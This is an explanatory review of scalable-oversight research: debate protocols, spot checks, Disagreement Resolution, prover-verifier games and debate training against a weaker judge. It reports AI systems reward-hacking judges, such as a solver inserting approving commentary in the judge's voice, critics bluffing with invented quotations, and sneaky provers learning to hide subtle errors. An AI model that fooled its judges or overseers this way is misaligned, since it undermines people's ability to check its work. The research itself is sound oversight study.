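Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which would have to be true. She knows that one is false but not which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each subclaim a probability of 90 percent and the whole claim a probability of zero. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90 percent is too low. Nine times out of ten the judge finds it true and she gains 0.1 (before adjusting for the stakes), and one time out of ten the judge finds it false and she loses 0.9, so on average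 she gains nothing. She would have won the earlier kind of debate because nobody could find the flaw, but here she gains nothing extra unless she can find an error in Bob's probabilities.

A dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a sound argument. If all ten subclaims are true, he can say that exactly one is false, which wrongly gives Alice's claim a probability of zero. When the judge finds a subclaim true, Bob loses only 0.1, and he would lose even less with more subclaims.

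The protocol therefore works for honest provers only if their arguments are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the main answer changes with probability at most ρε. In the example with ten subclaims, picking one at random and making it false changes each subclaim with probability only 0.1 but always overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 10.

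Now suppose Alice claims that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. The majority disappears only if at least one-sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, switch sides. Changing a random quarter of the supporting studies overturns the conclusion and changes each of them with probability 1/4, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

The theorem has two parts. An honest prover who can answer every subclaim and offers a ρ-stable argument earns at least

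1 / ρ^(d+1)

on average, where d is the depth of the debate, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, there is also an estimator with comparable computing power that limits her average reward to about this amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. If suitable arguments exist for nearly all the questions, a prover that maximises its reward against such an estimator will answer nearly all of them correctly.

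Wrong arguments lose on average whether they are stable or not. But a prover who knows only an unstable argument for a true answer also loses. This excludes many mathematical proofs, where one bad step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check the mathematical claims, leaving debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

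With ρ at 4 and a depth of 3, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/256, so training would need many debates to detect it. Bob's work also grows by a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round, which is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten. The proof that a good enough Bob exists uses a procedure that already has access to the right answers. Developers couldn't run that procedure, so training would have to find him another way. The guarantee also holds only on average across questions, so it may not hold for a particular one.

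The way the first version of the paper defined stability caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the definition given here comes from the corrected version of July 2026.

### Spot checks on robust arguments

Those three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how easily errors in them could overturn her conclusion. If the argument is too fragile, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that one. A human judge decides the last subclaim.

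Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers support a statistical assumption, but most do not. She must be wrong about at least one-sixth of all the papers, so if Bob picks at random one of those she counted as support, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing her. If she claims that only 50 of 99 papers support it, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, she loses for relying on such a fragile claim.

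A debate with d levels catches a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ at 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, and running 190 debates raises the chance of catching the error to 95 percent. If each claim split into 99 subclaims at every level, a full check would cover about 970,000 pieces. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if human verdicts are its only source of information about human judgment.

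The theorem assumes the final human verdict is always right, but even rare errors matter over many debates. If the judge is wrong 0.5 percent of the time, as in the last row of the first table, an honest Alice has about a 61 percent chance of losing at least one of the 190 debates. So the developer couldn't reject her for a single loss and would have to compare how often honest and dishonest provers lose, which takes more debates.

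Bob also acts much less like an opponent now, since he only has to calculate how fragile the argument is and draw a subclaim at random, without knowing which subclaims are false. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the opponent altogether. They object that debate relies on two equally able systems, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. In one of their protocols, a single system presents its work and the judge spot-checks it. This works if the conclusion would still hold with a small fraction ε of the answers wrong, and the number of human judgments needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε. They suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people, though neither helps if everyone makes the same mistake.

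These protocols don't help with true conclusions that depend on every step. There is also little evidence that models can learn to argue in pieces, and a step-by-step format failed when Kenton and colleagues tried it in reinforcement learning.

### Consultants who may change sides

In Disagreement Resolution, a method from Jiang and colleagues, the strong models may change sides. They look for the crux, the disputed premise, inference or subquestion that their disagreement depends on. The idea comes from human mediation, where a mediator helps the parties settle a dispute instead of deciding it for them.

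The researchers had pairs of models, called consultants, answer expert-level multiple-choice questions. They kept 620 cases in which the two disagreed and exactly one was right. On each turn, each consultant read the other's last argument and identified a crux. It then reconsidered its confidence, kept its answer or adopted the other's, and wrote a new argument. The exchange ended when the consultants agreed or after five turns, and a weaker model then read it and gave the final answer. In the debates used for comparison, neither consultant could change its answer.

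The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three datasets and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In the third row, the judge read arguments from two consultants who hadn't seen each other's.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Separate arguments | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
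| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better consultant's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 12.9 percentage points, but debate did very badly here. Since one of the two consultants was always right, a judge could have scored 50 percent by picking one of their answers at random. A judge who knew which consultant was better and always took its first answer would have done slightly better than Disagreement Resolution overall, although not with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2.

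Disagreement Resolution's advantage over debate also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a stronger judge and ranked the three judges on each dataset by how well they did alone. Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but was 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues left out the other pair of consultants because the judges' abilities hardly differed on those questions.

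Their explanation is that a weak judge can verify an agreement more easily than it can settle a dispute. But the judges seem to have verified very little. When the consultants agreed, GPT-4o-mini gave their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Disagreement Resolution helped the weakest judges mostly because the result depended less on their ability. On the SuperGPQA questions, both weak judges scored 64.7 percent after GPT-4o and Claude had tried to resolve their disagreement. After a debate, one scored 68.3 percent and the other 52.0.

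Accepting the consultants' agreement is dangerous when they agree on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. When Claude and GPT-4o disagreed on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, Claude's first answer was right 63.6 percent of the time. The two weak judges scored 38.6 and 37.5 percent after Disagreement Resolution, compared with 58.0 and 56.8 percent when they were given separate arguments. Since this pair of consultants nearly always reached agreement and the judge nearly always accepted it, the consultant with the right answer must have given it up in about three-fifths of the cases.

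In Jiang and colleagues' theory, collaboration helps a weak judge if the consultants are reasonably well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. They score calibration by counting high confidence as 0.75, medium as 0.5 and low as 0.25, then taking the squared difference from 1 if the answer is right or from 0 if it is wrong. A model that always reported high confidence would score about 0.06 on its right answers and 0.56 on its wrong ones. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so it must have reported high confidence nearly every time. If a model is equally confident whether it is right or wrong, its confidence doesn't help the other model decide whether to change sides, although the researchers describe the consultants as well calibrated when they chose right answers and much worse when they chose wrong ones.

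The experiment also guaranteed that one consultant started with the right answer, because the researchers used an answer key to select the questions. Nobody can do this when the answer is unknown, so both models could start out wrong. If they give the same wrong answer, they have no disagreement to resolve. Otherwise, each can only keep its own wrong answer or adopt the other's.

Dishonest consultants may be a bigger problem for this method than for debate, although Jiang and colleagues consider the two similarly vulnerable. In debate, an opponent keeps arguing against a dishonest system, but in Disagreement Resolution, a dishonest system that persuades the other consultant leaves the judge with nobody to object. Training could make this worse, because two systems rewarded whenever the judge accepted their answer could learn to agree quickly on anything. The researchers tested the method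 without training any models on the judge's verdicts.

The experiment also gives very little evidence on whether finding a crux helps a weak judge decide. Only 12 exchanges ended with the consultants still disagreeing, so the judge almost never had a dispute to settle.

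## Training a strong model to write for a small verifier

A judge who accepts an answer because two strong systems agree on it hasn't checked the answer. A prover-verifier game tries to make checking possible with only one strong system. The strong model (the prover) writes a solution, and a much weaker model (the verifier) scores it. Training rewards the prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. No opponent points out mistakes, so the verifier has to find them on its own.

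Anil, Zhang and colleagues proposed the game and tried it on toy problems in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first large test, using language models and grade-school mathematics, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024).

### A prover that always argues for yes

The original game uses yes-or-no questions. The verifier tries to answer correctly, while the prover tries to get a "yes" whatever the right answer is. They therefore cooperate when the answer is yes and compete when it is no. If p is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes", the prover's penalty is always

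−log p.

The prover's penalty is −log p whether the answer is yes or no. The verifier's penalty is −log p when the answer is yes and −log(1 − p) when it is no. If p is 0.9, the prover's penalty is about 0.11 in either case, while the verifier's is about 0.11 if the answer is yes and 2.30 if it is no.

Anil and colleagues want the verifier to have two properties from the theory of interactive proofs. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it when the answer is yes. It is sound if no prover can convince it when the answer is no. For example, a verifier that judges whether a sudoku has a solution is complete and sound if it says "yes" exactly when the prover sends a filled-in grid that breaks no rule. A verifier that accepts everything is complete but not sound, and the reverse is true of one that rejects everything.

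Whether the game produces such a verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn to use any hint about the right answer in the prover's messages, so the prover does best to send messages that carry no information. If the verifier commits first, before it sees the question, it does best to accept only real proofs, because the prover will then supply them wherever they exist. Anil and colleagues proved that every equilibrium of this verifier-first game is complete and sound if the verifier has a complete and sound rule available. When both commit at once, they can also get stuck in an equilibrium where the verifier ignores the prover.

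In one test, the verifier had to say whether a ten-by-ten grid of red and blue squares contained a plus sign of a certain colour. It could examine only part of the grid, and the prover told it where to look. The researchers trained one verifier in the game and another with a prover that always cooperated. They then froze both verifiers and continued to train the provers to fool them. In a separate test, they optimized the provers' messages directly. The second verifier had learned to trust its prover, and it now said "yes" to every grid where the answer was no. The first still rejected practically all of them. (The tables call this score precision, but a precision of zero is impossible for a verifier that also accepts every true case. The captions call it specificity, the share of "no" cases that the verifier gets right, which fits.)

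### Helpful and sneaky roles

A mathematics problem has many possible answers, so the prover can't just argue for "yes". Kirchner and colleagues gave it two roles. In both, it should write a solution that convinces the verifier, but the solution should be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. A single model plays both roles and is told which one to play. For the sneaky role, it is also told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer. The verifier sees one solution at a time, as in consultancy, but it was trained on solutions already marked right or wrong.

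Let c be 1 if a solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. Completeness here means that the helpful prover achieves c = 1 and v = 1 on every problem. Soundness means that v = 0 whenever c = 0, for any prover from the same family of models. Neither people nor neural networks can meet these standards perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues aim for a helpful prover that is usually right and usually believed, and a verifier that is rarely fooled under limited attack.

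In their theory, the verifier's reward is

R_V = −½ E[ℓ(v_h, c_h)] − ½ E[ℓ(v_s, c_s)],

where h and s mark the helpful and sneaky solutions, E is the average over problems, and ℓ is a penalty that is smallest when the score matches the truth. The prover's reward is

R_P = ½ E[r(v_h, c_h)] + ½ E[r(v_s, 1 − c_s)].

The second term in each bracket is 1 when the solution fits the prover's role. A solution that fits always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, the reward increases with the verifier's score.

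Training runs in rounds:

1. The researchers train a fresh copy of the small model to score right solutions above wrong ones. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, and half of them are wrong.
2. A fresh copy of the large model receives different problems and, for each one, a helpful or sneaky role.
3. The verifier scores each solution, and software compares the final answer with an answer key. The two results determine the prover's reward.
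4. The round usually ends when the sneaky solutions score as high as the correct helpful ones. The new solutions join the next verifier's training data, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

The reward that worked best in practice breaks one of the theory's rules. The researchers take several solutions to the same problem and subtract their average score from each one's score. A solution above the average earns the difference if it fits the role and loses it if it doesn't. Any solution below the average earns −1. The following scores are invented:

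| Verifier's score | Difference from average | Final answer | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2.5 | Right | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | Wrong | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −1 | Right | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

Under this reward, a helpful prover loses more for a correct but unconvincing solution than for a wrong but slightly convincing one. A second version put correctness first, as the theory requires, but worked less well. With this version, the helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed so much in style that even a very small model could tell them apart. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of finding the error, though they say they may not have tuned this version well.

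### What hurried readers could check

As a baseline, the researchers trained the prover only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, its solutions were mostly unintelligible even when the answers were right.

They then asked people to judge whether solutions were correct within 45 seconds, without paper or a calculator. The main study collected 15,983 judgments from 75 people. The paper charts their accuracy without stating the percentages, but OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from a model trained only for correctness as when judging less optimized ones.

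| Solutions | Prover's accuracy | How well people judged them |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Lowest | Well |
| Trained for correctness alone | Highest | Nearly twice as many errors |
| Helpful prover, last round | In between | As well as before training |
| Sneaky prover | Wrong on purpose | Fairly well at first, then worse over the rounds |

People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on, although the prover had learned to write for a small model and had never received a human verdict. Nobody had trained the people on its solutions either. Kirchner and colleagues found this transfer to people surprising.

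The time limit probably exaggerates the benefit. Solutions from the model trained only for correctness also grew longer, so some people may have run out of time rather than failed to follow the reasoning. The experiment doesn't show how well they would have done with ten minutes.

The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. The researchers warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue could explain why people got worse, whereas practice should have made them better.

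The errors in the sneaky solutions changed between rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In an example OpenAI gives from round 1, the sneaky prover correctly finds that Shawna is 9 but then claims that 5 × 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, and every later calculation is right. A reader who checks only the arithmetic would catch the first error but miss the second.

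Another round 3 solution divides 1,150 square feet of wall by the 400 square feet that a gallon of paint covers, gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, and rounds up to 4 gallons instead of 3. The rounding makes the mistake harder to notice. But some late errors were still obvious. One solution from the same round claims that November has 11 days.

### How much smaller the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues measured the gap between the prover and the verifier by the computing power used to pretrain each. They kept the prover the same and varied the verifier.

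| Verifier's computing power, compared with the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers, poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Helpful prover improves, and sneaky prover finds it harder to fool the verifier |
| Equal | Strong provers, poor legibility, verifier no harder to fool in later rounds |

The smallest verifier may have been unable to check the solutions, and a verifier that can't recognise good reasoning can't train the prover to produce it. With this verifier, the prover answered a problem about ages by repeatedly promising to introduce "useful concepts" and then adding up dollars.

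The largest verifier's failure is more surprising, since a better checker should be harder to fool. The researchers suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. A capable verifier may also put little pressure on the prover to write simply, because it can follow solutions that would confuse a person.

Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers used three different rewards to train separate sneaky provers to attack them. After the first round, a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's computing power withstood all three attacks for as long as they ran, while one with 1/1,000 fell to two of them until round 4.

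This is some of the most direct evidence that a trainer can set the gap between a strong model and its judge too wide or too narrow. The range that worked is broad, though, and the results don't show where between 1/60 and equal size the method stops working. The researchers tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for the 1/1,000 verifier and used the same mixture for the others, so some of the failed runs might have worked with better settings. The main human study used only solutions written for the 1/1,000 verifier, so it doesn't show which verifier size produces the most legible writing for people.

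In another experiment, the researchers dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for the small verifier's score, much as ordinary feedback training does. The verifiers generally became harder to fool over the rounds, but people judged the solutions no better. This comparison comes from the same pilot study, so it is only weak evidence that the roles and answer key made the difference.

### The legibility tax

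The helpful prover never became as accurate as the one trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at 60 and 80 percent. According to OpenAI, legibility training achieved half of the improvement that training for correctness did. Together, these figures imply that the prover started at about 40 percent, so the performance gap recovered was

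(60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5.

The 20-point loss may overstate how much legible writing reduces accuracy. The prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so pressure to write simply could also restrict how it solved the problem. The baseline also gained some of its accuracy late in training, after its solutions had become hard to read. An earlier version would have been less accurate but more legible, although the researchers knew of no principled way to decide when to stop training.

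Newer models show a similar but weaker conflict. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) took the reasoning that 12 open models wrote before answering, cut it off at various points and asked much smaller models to finish the problem. The most accurate of the 12, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for how much its reasoning helped the smaller models. The correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was weak (−0.39), and there were exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, was among the four most accurate models and was also the most helpful.

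On competition mathematics, small models were better at checking whether reasoning was correct when it came from the more helpful models. On graduate-level science, this relationship disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length. They suggest that checking the science required facts that the small models didn't know and couldn't work out from the text. The study did not include human readers, and it doesn't show that making a model's reasoning more helpful would make it easier to check.

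### One model solves, another translates

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite the solution for the reader. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver for correctness, froze it, and then trained a translator to turn the solver's rough work into a solution that a verifier could check.

The translator also has two roles. As a faithful translator, it must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. As a sneaky translator, it sees the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. Completeness now requires only that the verifier accept the faithful version whenever its answer is right, so a model can be fully checkable and still get some problems wrong.

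Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator, and Qwen2-1.5B, with about a fifth as many parameters, as the verifier. They tested the system on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the older method | 22.3% |

The translator preserved almost all of the solver's accuracy because its instructions contained the solver's final answer and told it to end with that answer, which it did 99.8 percent of the time. The result shows that a developer can add a translator without losing much accuracy, but it doesn't show that the translation is easier to check.

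The 22.3 percent figure is also a poor estimate of the legibility tax. Kim and Lee used much weaker models than OpenAI's, changed the training algorithm and the reward, and gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. They stopped in round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. The older method also gave the prover no room for rough work before its final solution, while the new system had all of the solver's notes. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this difference alone could have caused much of the loss.

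They did not test legibility with people, but judged it by reading sample solutions. These became shorter and more structured, though one sample suggests that this isn't always an improvement. Readers borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. By round 8, the faithful translator notes the 42, calculates that 3 × 42 is 126, then gives 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps and gives 126. To tell which answer is right, the verifier has to supply the missing addition. An early version of the solution was much wordier but included that step.

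A preliminary attempt with Qwen2-0.5B, a verifier a third of the size, improved legibility only a little. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that a verifier can be too small, but Kim and Lee tried only two sizes and collected no measurements from readers.

A translator can also make wrong solutions look better. This solver was wrong on 43 percent of the problems, and a faithful translator has to present those answers too. In the theory, the translator is rewarded more for making them convincing, so only the verifier's soundness protects the reader. Kim and Lee's training reward partly corrects this. When the solver is wrong, it penalizes the translator more for a very convincing translation than for a mildly convincing one. But this is possible only because the reward is calculated using the right answers.

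### Answer keys and practice at deception

Both methods need correct answers throughout training. The verifier learns from solutions already marked right or wrong, and the prover's reward depends on whether the correctness of its answer fits its role. A developer with an answer key doesn't need a verifier to mark those problems, so the method is useful for oversight only if the prover still writes legibly and the verifier still judges well on problems without a key. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that training on many subjects would achieve this, but they trained on one dataset of fairly easy problems and did not test other subjects. Some debate training uses a fixed judge's verdicts instead of correct labels.

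The training also gives the model practice at misleading people. The sneaky prover learned to hide its errors from the verifier, and in the pilot study people also became worse at finding them. Its solutions could help train critics to find subtle mistakes. But the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different instructions, so a developer who released the helpful prover would also release a model that had practised deception. To avoid this, the developer could train them as separate models and keep the sneaky one private. Some risk would remain, because ordinary training on human feedback can also make a model more misleading, even without a sneaky role.

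## Training debaters against a fixed, weaker judge

Unlike prover-verifier games, debate training can work without correct answers, because the reward depends only on the judge's verdict. As a result, nothing corrects the judge when it is wrong. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured what happens when a model trains for a long time on a weaker judge's verdicts, and whether a critic stops the model from exploiting the judge's errors.

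Arnesen and colleagues had trained debaters to argue for assigned answers about hidden stories. Kenton's team instead let the model choose its own answer to a mathematics problem, and checked whether the model became more accurate rather than whether the judge did.

### One model in two roles

The strong model was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was not trained. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. Half were used for training and the rest were held out for validation. The judge could solve 66.7 percent of the validation problems itself. The strong model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it, so the capability gap emerged during training.

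The researchers compared four kinds of training:

- **Alone.** The model, as solver, writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is right.
- **With a critic.** The same model, with different instructions, writes a critique, and the judge reads both.
- **With a rebuttal.** The solver also replies to the critique before the judge decides.
- **With verified rewards.** Software compares the final answer with the known one. This run serves as the ceiling.

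The solver and the critic can each reason at length in hidden text before writing what the judge sees. The judge then gives eight separate verdicts on the exchange. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is the rest, so if six of the eight favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Averaging reduces the effect of the judge's random errors, but not of an error it makes all eight times.

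Outside the verified-rewards run, the study used the correct answers only to measure the effects of training. In their post about the study, Kenton and colleagues don't require the critic to be honest, since a developer would deploy only the solver's first response. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts are, and they accept that it may lie if this improves the solver's answers.

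### Measuring exploitation in both directions

A solver can exploit the judge by getting wrong solutions approved, and a critic can exploit it by getting right solutions rejected. To detect both, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

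Here TP and FN are the numbers of right solutions that the judge approves and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong ones that it approves and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The researchers treat a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

In the following invented example, the judge reads 100 solutions, of which 70 are right.

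| Judge | Right approved | Right rejected | Wrong approved | Wrong rejected | Solver's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Exploited by the solver | 69 | 1 | 25 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| Exploited by the critic | 35 | 35 | 2 | 28 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

The solver's reward rises in one case and falls in the other, but the MCC falls in both. A developer who saw only the reward in the second row might think the solver had become much better at mathematics.

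### A slightly higher peak that lasts

When the solver trained alone, the result resembled the second row. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy on the validation problems rose and then declined, while the judge's MCC fell steadily. With a critic, the reward rose less, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off about 40 percent of the way through training without collapsing.

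| Training | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 72.6% |
| With a critic | 74.7% |
| With verified rewards | 77.3% |

The performance gap recovered is

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7,

or about 45 percent. This figure is sensitive to the ceiling, which comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were 75.9 percent, the bottom of its 95 percent interval, the same two points would be about two-thirds of the gap. The researchers also give a 99.87 percent probability that the critic's peak is the higher one, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

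The stable accuracy matters more than the extra two points. The solver trained alone reaches 72.6 percent only if the developer stops training at the right moment, and finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers. Without them, the developer would see the reward keep rising after accuracy had started to fall, and would probably train for too long. Stopping late does little harm when the solver is trained with a critic.

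Part of the delay may come from slower training. To keep training with two players stable, the researchers made each update to the model a quarter of the usual size, and only half of each batch trained the solver. After the same number of steps, the solver with a critic had therefore trained less than the solver alone. Training a solver alone at the slower rate would show how much this contributes to the delay. Slower training by itself doesn't easily explain the higher peak, though.

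### How the solver won over the judge

The solver trained alone learned to add commentary in the voice of the judge or an approving critic. By the time training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such commentary. The solver also took unjustified shortcuts, wrote in an authoritative tone and sometimes claimed that the problem itself was faulty. Meanwhile, the judge's visible reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

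In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day. She has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the solver must count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still on the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and that letter 9 comes first each time. But letter 9 might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the remaining letters, or she might have typed it before lunch. The correct count is 704. The solver surrounded its answer with remarks that it was sound and easy to follow, and the judge repeated the reasoning and approved the answer.

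The solver had been told that the judge might be less capable and that the reasoning had to be exceptionally legible. In the solution about the letters, the solver states that it has met this requirement. Asking a model to write for a weaker reader evidently doesn't help much if the model is rewarded for whatever that reader approves.

Skill at exploiting the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When the researchers used only a fifth of the problems for training, the model trained with verified rewards learned those problems faster but improved less on new ones. The solver trained on the judge's verdicts lost less of its reward on new problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on all sorts of questions, whereas a mathematical method works only on some. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore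 affect how a model answers many others.

A critic helped the judge catch such errors. In one problem, the solver had to find the smallest value of a quantity E for which a cubic equation has three positive roots. It answered with the smallest value that passed a preliminary test, about 3.62. The critic, limited to 100 words, replied that the equation has only one real root at that value. The judge worked out that all three roots would have to be equal there, which requires E to be 3, and rejected the answer. In another problem, the critic claimed that a correct solution had mishandled a special case. The judge checked the algebra and dismissed the objection.

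### Limiting the critic's words

These results depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary experiments without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. When the judge rejects nearly everything, right and wrong solutions earn almost the same reward, so the solver has little to learn from.

The critic has an advantage even without the judge's preference for length, because it sees the solution first and can adapt its attack, while the solver must write something that survives any attack. Kenton and colleagues therefore told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. The solver's first response had no such limit. The critic could still reason at any length in its hidden text, so the limit restricted how much the judge had to read but not how thoroughly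 the critic could look for errors.

Training and peaks were similar under all three limits, so having a limit seems to have mattered more than its exact value within this range. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used more emphasis and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues expect a critic to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts it.

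The limit also restricts honest criticism, because a critic that has to leave out half its explanation of a subtle error may lose to a flawed solution. The researchers would prefer a rule that stops exploitation without restricting explanation, or a judge strong enough to need no rule, but they have neither. A developer who has no correct answers can at least notice a critic that wins almost every time, but would find it much harder to notice good critiques that were never written because they didn't fit the limit.

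### Instructions that training overrides

The critic became hostile even when its prompt did not ask it to. One prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker", confirm right solutions and mention only errors that changed the answer. Another told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and both prompts led to the same behaviour. Sometimes it pointed out steps that the solver had skipped. At other times it complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. These complaints won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

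The same thing happened with instructions to deceive. When the researchers told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the same peak as before, both alone and with a critic, because solving the problem properly was the easier way to win. When both players in a debate were told to mislead and the judge was weakened, accuracy still peaked at roughly the usual level, though the judge's verdicts were worse.

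As the researchers say, this is a mild test because a prompt is easier to override than a habit learned in training. They add in their post that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try as hard as they can to win, which colluding models would not do.

### A weaker judge needs another round

To learn how the protocol should change for a weaker judge, the researchers stopped Flash Lite from reasoning before its verdict and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. It could then barely solve problems itself and had to rely on what the players wrote.

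The solver trained alone exploited the weaker judge much sooner. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. With all three turns, the solver's validation accuracy nearly matched what it had reached with the ordinary judge and a single critique. The rebuttal did not help the ordinary judge, because one critique already kept its verdicts stable.

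This is the study's clearest evidence on matching. A judge needs only the critique if it can check the critique itself; otherwise it may also need the solver's rebuttal. The result also qualifies the finding by Elasky and colleagues that rebuttals make no difference to verdicts on finished answers, because their critics had not trained against the judge. With the weakened judge, Kenton's critics learned to bluff by inventing quotations or accusing the solver of misreading the problem, and a rebuttal lets the solver correct these claims.

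The solver didn't always use that chance well. Its rebuttals also became emphatic and accusatory, which is not the kind of exchange debate was meant to produce. Still, the judge paid more attention to mathematical detail than with a single critique, and the solver's opening solutions improved.

The weakened judge's MCC with a rebuttal started lower than the ordinary judge's with a critique but declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this rate may matter more than the starting level. The solver can keep learning, though more slowly, from a mediocre judge whose accuracy holds steady, but if it learns to fool a good judge, training will eventually reinforce the wrong behavior.

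### Numbered steps and paired solutions

In one experiment without a critic, the solver had to write numbered steps, each with a character limit, so that the judge could check them one by one. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took up capacity that the model needed for mathematics.

The result is evidence against relying on short steps alone. It is only weak evidence against debate protocols that divide an argument into pieces, because in those protocols an opponent or a random draw chooses the piece the judge examines. Here the judge had to check every step, with no help finding the bad one.

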